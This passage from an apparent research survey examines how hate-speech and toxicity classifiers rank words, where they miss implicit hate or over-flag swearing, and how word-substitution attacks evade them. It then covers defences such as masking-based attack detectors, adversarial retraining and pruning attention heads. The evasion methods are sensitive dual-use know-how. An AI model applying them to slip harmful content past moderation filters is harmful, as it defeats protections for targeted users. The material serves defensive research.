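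Hateful messages often contain no hate word. Mou, Ye and Lee (2020), in *SWE2*, checked 16,703 hateful tweets against a list of hate words and found that 4,425 (26%) contained none. (The paper gives 12,378 as the number with at least one, but its breakdown adds up to 12,278.) Their classifier detected 69.0% of the hateful tweets with no listed word, 99.1% of those with one and all of those with several.

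Both results depend on how the researchers collected the tweets. About three-quarters of the hateful tweets came from a collection other researchers built by searching for hate words and hashtags, so the true share without a listed word is probably higher than 26%. Most of the harmless tweets came from a sample that excluded tweets with a listed word or a negative tone. A classifier trained on this data could do very well just by looking for listed words, so the 99.1% is less impressive than it seems.

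These gaps also affect robustness tests, because an attack starts from texts the classifier has labelled correctly and so leaves out the hostile texts the classifier misses. If the detection rates apply to all the hateful tweets, about 20% of the tweets left to attack would contain no listed word, compared with 26% of the full set. The top-ranked words would then appear to be offensive more often than if the classifier detected every kind of hostility.

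The effect could be much larger on Twitch, a live-streaming site. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent messages from four datasets to private streams and recorded which ones AutoMod, the site's moderation tool, blocked. At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages. On the two datasets of implicit hate (hostility expressed through hints and stereotypes), it caught 6% and 7%.

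The researchers asked a large language model to look for swear words in the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed from three of the datasets. It found none in 89.8% of them. This figure alone doesn't show that AutoMod depends on swear words, because one of those datasets consists mostly of implicit hate, and swear words could be just as rare across all the hateful messages.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Shukla and colleagues took 110 messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of each group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod caught all 110. This comes close to measuring sufficiency directly, since it tests whether inserting a word changes the decision. The texts were already hostile, so the experiment doesn't show that a slur is sufficient in a friendly message. Twitch also appears to block some slurs with a fixed list before messages reach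 AutoMod, so part of the result may be due to that list rather than a trained classifier.

No comparable necessity and sufficiency scores exist for slurs in the study by Balkır and colleagues, who tested only the two group names.

Positive words can also contribute to missed hostility. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used SHAP to examine the errors of the five commercial services. In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" were among those that lowered the score most. Such a word should be at the bottom of a toxicity ranking, but the gradient norm, which has no sign, could put it at the top.

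When a harmless word ranks first in a hostile text that has no insulting words, a tester can check whether the classifier is responding to the hostile meaning by changing that meaning while keeping most of the words. For example, the edited sentence "People like that never need things explained twice" is no longer an insult. If its toxicity score is much lower than the original's, the classifier is using context sensibly. If the score hardly changes, the classifier is probably reacting to words such as "people" whatever the sentence means.

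### Rude words in harmless text

A word can be rude without making the text toxic, for example in a joke between friends, a quotation, or a slur that members of a group have reclaimed. The classifier trained by Ebert and colleagues wrongly labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic, with "pee" among its top-ranked words. To find out why, they looked for training comments with similar top-ranked words and found several that used "pee" abusively. They examined 28 surprising errors this way and found a likely explanation for 22. When they used PMI instead of gradients, they found one for 20, so the gradients added little here.

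*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports that harmless swearing caused many more false alarms than group names. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets flagged 8.4% of non-toxic tweets with an inoffensive group name and 63.4% of those with a swear word or other offensive word not tied to a group. The rate was 81.0% for non-toxic tweets with an offensive word about a group, but the percentages in the paper are consistent with a sample of only 14 such tweets.

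Chuang and colleagues also tried removing all the listed words before training and testing. False alarms rose to 18.3% on tweets with group names and fell only slightly, to 61.7%, on tweets with swear words. The classifier could evidently use other words that often appear with the listed ones. If deleting a suspicious word changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has no bias, especially if it has been retrained without that word.

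AutoMod has a similar problem with harmless messages. On a dataset that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, about 73% of the messages it wrongly blocked contained swearing. Shukla and colleagues also chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had a language model use them in educational or supportive sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear.

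Machine-written text can contain a lot of harmless swearing. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, often for emphasis, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 46.3% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts and 81.5% of GPT-3.5's. Swearing probably explains part of the difference, but GPT-4's texts also had a more varied vocabulary and were harder to read.

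Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues compared several causes of false alarms by reading a sample of the errors alongside their SHAP scores. The table shows some of these causes, each as a share of all the causes they recorded for that service.

| Service | Group name in neutral text | Slur | Swearing | Reclaimed word | Reply opposing hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 16% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
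| OpenAI | 15% | 13% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Google | 18% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 16% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Perspective | 6% | 23% | 6% | 0% | 9% |

Swearing accounts for few of these errors, but it caused very frequent false alarms in the tweets. The two results are compatible because the table shows how many errors had each cause, while the tweet study measured how often texts with a given kind of word were misclassified. The commercial services were also given different texts, many of them about minority groups. The categories are partly a matter of judgement. The two researchers who assigned them had an agreement of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also used the SHAP scores to help decide, so a misleading score could have led them to the wrong cause.

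When a rude word ranks first in a harmless text, the classifier is often ignoring context. A tester can check by adding the word to several friendly sentences that the classifier labels non-toxic without it. If the label keeps changing to toxic, the word is enough to trigger that label by itself, and the classifier is at fault. If the label never changes, the word may matter only in combination with others, or the importance score may have exaggerated its effect.

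Quoted insults need another test, because the rest of the text may also be toxic. In the earlier example, "he called me an idiot, the donkey", the writer's own insult is "donkey". If masking "idiot" makes the label non-toxic but masking "donkey" does not, the classifier relies on the quoted insult. If the label stays toxic in both cases, the tester should mask both words together before concluding that the classifier is at fault, because either word alone may be enough to make the label toxic.

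Sometimes the top-ranked words have no visible connection with toxicity. *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (Wang and Chang, 2022) used GPT-2, an early language model, to judge posts without training it for the task. GPT-2 labelled an automatic warning about a failed login as toxic, and LIME highlighted the hashtag "#HackAlert" and the word "password". GPT-2 did only slightly better than guessing on the paper's datasets, so odd rankings are unsurprising. LIME could also have chosen the wrong words. Masking both words and checking whether the toxicity score falls would show whether GPT-2 had relied on them.

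## How defenders use the same rankings

Attacks that rank words mostly change the words a classifier is most sensitive to, so a defender can use the same ranking to check for tampering. Defenders can also retrain the classifier on texts these attacks have altered, or score parts of the network instead of words.

### Detecting altered texts by masking words

An attack usually stops as soon as the label flips, so the altered text is often only just past the classifier's threshold, where any further change can have a large effect. Masking a word that the attacker put in should therefore affect the model more than masking a word that was important all along. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), the detector by Tuck and Verma, looks for this pattern.

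1. It ranks the words of the text by importance score.
2. It masks the top 20 words, one at a time.
3. It measures how far each mask moves the embedding of the whole text, which is the average of the vectors in the model's last layer. If e is the original embedding and e_k is the embedding with word k masked, the word's sensitivity is s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k).
4. A small recurrent network reads the importance and sensitivity of each word in order, with zeros for words outside the top 20, and decides whether someone has altered the text.

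In the paper's example, an attack changes "awful" to "terrible" in a one-line film review. Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on news, film reviews and business reviews, but not on toxic text. They used three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug) and two target models, RoBERTa and the similar DeBERTa. Half the texts were altered, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives detection accuracy averaged over attacks and models. The last column shows how many times more sensitive the masked words were in altered texts than in unaltered ones.

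| Ranking | News | Film reviews | Business reviews | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 80% | 76% | 1.88 |
| Attention rollout | 79% | 81% | 78% | 1.91 |
| Attention × gradient | 83% | 86% | 85% | 1.84 |
| Gradient norm | 87% | 88% | 90% | 1.93 |

The last column shows that randomly chosen words were also nearly twice as sensitive in altered texts. This is evidence against the original idea, because the whole text seems to be less stable, not just the words the attacker changed.

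Using gradients still improved accuracy by about 11 points over random selection. But the random version also gives every selected word an importance of 1, so the recurrent network loses the importance scores as well as the better choice of words. A test that selected words at random but kept their gradient scores would show which loss matters more.

With gradients, accuracy was below 85% in five of the 18 combinations, all involving BERT-ATTACK. GPS's performance also depends on which attacks it was trained to recognise. A version trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 of 0.94 on that attack but 0.65 on BERT-ATTACK.

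### Finding the altered words

On business reviews with RoBERTa, the top 20 words in the gradient ranking included over 80% of the altered words when the attack had changed between one and six. The attention ranking did much worse once an attack had changed more than six words, and located fewer than 40% of the altered words in the most heavily altered reviews.

Rankings that put the altered words nearer the top generally led to better detection of BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.52. For DeepWordBug the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Yet GPS with gradients detected DeepWordBug best of all, at 93% on average. DeepWordBug's odd spellings may disturb the embedding so much that it hardly matters which words the detector masks.

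Ranking words can also reduce the computation needed for detection. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a detector that masks every word in turn, has RoBERTa fill each gap and counts how often the label changes. Using gradients to choose which 70% of the words to skip lowered F1 by no more than half a point in most of the paper's 48 tests. About 86% of the skipped words were safe to ignore, but so were at least 70% of all words, so skipping words at random would have done nearly as well by this measure.

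An earlier system, *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tries to repair the text as well as detect attacks. It feeds four gradient-based importance scores into a detector. If the detector flags a text, the system replaces the high-scoring words with their most common synonyms and classifies the result. The detector's F1 was 89.9% to 97.5% on attacks that swap words, but 76.9% to 85.1% on attacks that alter characters or rewrite sentences. When the system chose which words to replace by part of speech or rarity instead of gradient, accuracy on altered texts fell by 6 to 16 points, so the ranking helps with repair.

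### False alarms and the wrong label

A defender sees only the altered text and its new label, while the attacker ranked the words using the original label, so their rankings can be quite different. Suppose an attack has turned the toy text into "those people are silly fools", and the toy classifier gives no weight to either new word. The text now has a 0.731 probability of being non-toxic. Masking "silly" or "fools" doesn't change that probability, but masking "people" raises it to 0.881. A detector that looks for changes in probability would therefore suspect "people", the one content word the attacker did not change.

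Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, raise this objection and add that gradients also pick out the meaningful words in ordinary text. Masking several of those words can change the classifier's output even if nobody has tampered with the text, which causes false alarms. Their detector looks for the five words that fit their context worst, rather than the most important ones. It finds them with ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced, then masks all five and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes.

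GradMask, another detector, masks the one or two words with the largest gradients. When both detectors were set to flag 10% of unaltered texts by mistake, RTD-Guard caught 98.1% of the news texts altered by PWWS and GradMask caught 90.9%. On business reviews, the figures were 97.6% and 94.8%. Gradients therefore work fairly well if the detector masks very few words. RTD-Guard may do worse on toxic comments than on news and reviews, because slang and ordinary typing errors can also look out of place.

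A 10% false alarm rate would be a serious problem on a real site. If 100 of 10,000 comments were altered, a detector that caught 98 of them would also flag 990 unaltered comments, so only 9% of its warnings would be right.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector checks the top-ranked words could change lower-ranked ones instead. But in the BERT-ATTACK comparison, an attack that started with the least important words succeeded less often and changed more words. GPS might still catch such an attack, because it ranks the words after the attack, and a replacement that flips the label may well rank high even if the original word did not. The random version of GPS also caught many altered texts without looking for important words.

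Tuck and Verma did not test GPS against an attacker who knew how it worked. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues that evaluations should assume such knowledge, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public. In the closest test, Rusert's *RedHerring Attack* (2025), an attacker who could query three other detectors reduced their accuracy by 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and dataset. That attack caused false alarms instead of hiding changes, so it does not show that attackers could escape detection by avoiding top-ranked words.

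### Retraining on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels, so that the classifier learns to label them correctly. Bespalov and colleagues did this with ToxicTrap and then attacked the retrained classifiers. The table shows the results on tweets.

| Training | Ranking used in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
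| ToxicTrap with masking | Masking | 72.2% | 11.2% |
| ToxicTrap with deletion | Deletion | 71.5% | 22.0% |
| Five other attacks | Masking | 72.2% | 6.1% |
| Five other attacks | Deletion | 71.5% | 8.3% |

Each classifier was tested only against the ranking it had trained on, so the first two rows don't show that masking produces better training examples. One of the paper's tables also lists the 11.2% result under deletion. No classifier was trained on texts whose words were altered in random order, so it is unclear whether the ranking matters for training at all.

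Training the classifier on five other attacks gave the best protection against ToxicTrap. Those attacks also rank words by importance, and some use similar substitutes, so ToxicTrap was not entirely new to the classifier. This training lowered recall on unaltered tweets, averaged over the three labels, from 0.71 to 0.64, while training on ToxicTrap alone raised it slightly.

Retraining helped much less on the Jigsaw comments. After training with masking, the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 60.3% for the classifier with two labels and from 98.8% to 71.7% for the one that gives several labels at once. The attack also needed about twice as many queries and changed nearly twice as many words.

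### Switching off parts of the network

Furniturewala and Zubiaga applied the idea behind deletion scores to attention heads, the parts of a network that each compute one set of attention weights. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 heads each. The researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how the loss changed on texts that had fooled the classifier. If the loss fell, that head was contributing to the error.

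Accuracy on these texts was almost zero. On Jigsaw comments, switching off the worst head raised it by 70.4 points for RoBERTa and 50.5 points for BERT. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the gain was about 24 points for both models and 37.3 points for Llama Guard 2. For BERT and RoBERTa, heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half, so the gains did not depend on the particular texts used to choose the heads.

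The next table compares accuracy on altered texts after switching off two heads and after two kinds of retraining. "Shifted embeddings" means training on embeddings moved slightly in the direction that most increases the loss.

| Classifier and data | Two heads off | Shifted embeddings | Added altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
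| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, switching off attention heads looks like the best choice when few comments are toxic. With 7.9% of the unaltered comments toxic, it lowered accuracy on them by at most 0.6 points, while adding altered texts to the training data lowered it by 6 to 11 points. But the heads that are switched off mainly detect toxicity, and when 90% of the comments were toxic, switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 36.9 points.

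The attacked texts had the same imbalance. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so at least 76% of the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa must have made a harmless comment look toxic. Making the classifier less likely to label comments toxic corrects those errors. The 70-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the method would stop altered insults from getting through, and the method could let more unaltered insults through.

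The benefit also varied between groups. Turning off two attention heads raised BERT's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments by 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people and 57.5 points for those mentioning white people. Some groups gained 90 points or more, but each of those figures is based on fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe this as unequal vulnerability, but these figures measure how much the repair helped each group, not how often the attack succeeded.

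### Restoring disguised insults

A simpler defence keeps a list of offensive words and restores their normal spelling before the text reaches the classifier. This can work well against attacks that misspell insults. In the toy classifier, restoring either "stupid" or "idiots" brings back the toxic label, so the defence needs to recognise only one of them.

This defence does nothing against attacks on other words. In the earlier example, changing "observations" to "terms" made the classifier miss an insult, but "imbeciles" was still there and correctly spelled, so the defence would find nothing to restore. It would also miss an insult replaced with a correctly spelled synonym, unless the synonym was on its list and the defence flagged listed words directly.

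In Aggarwal and Zesch's test on tweets with few swear words, the classifiers relied mostly on words outside the fixed lexicon, so restoring the lexicon's words would have done little to protect them. A looser matching rule would catch more disguised spellings, but it could also change "idiom" to "idiot" and so add an insult to a harmless comment. Anyone testing such a defence should report the attack success rate separately for changes to listed words and changes to all other words, and check how many harmless comments the defence alters.
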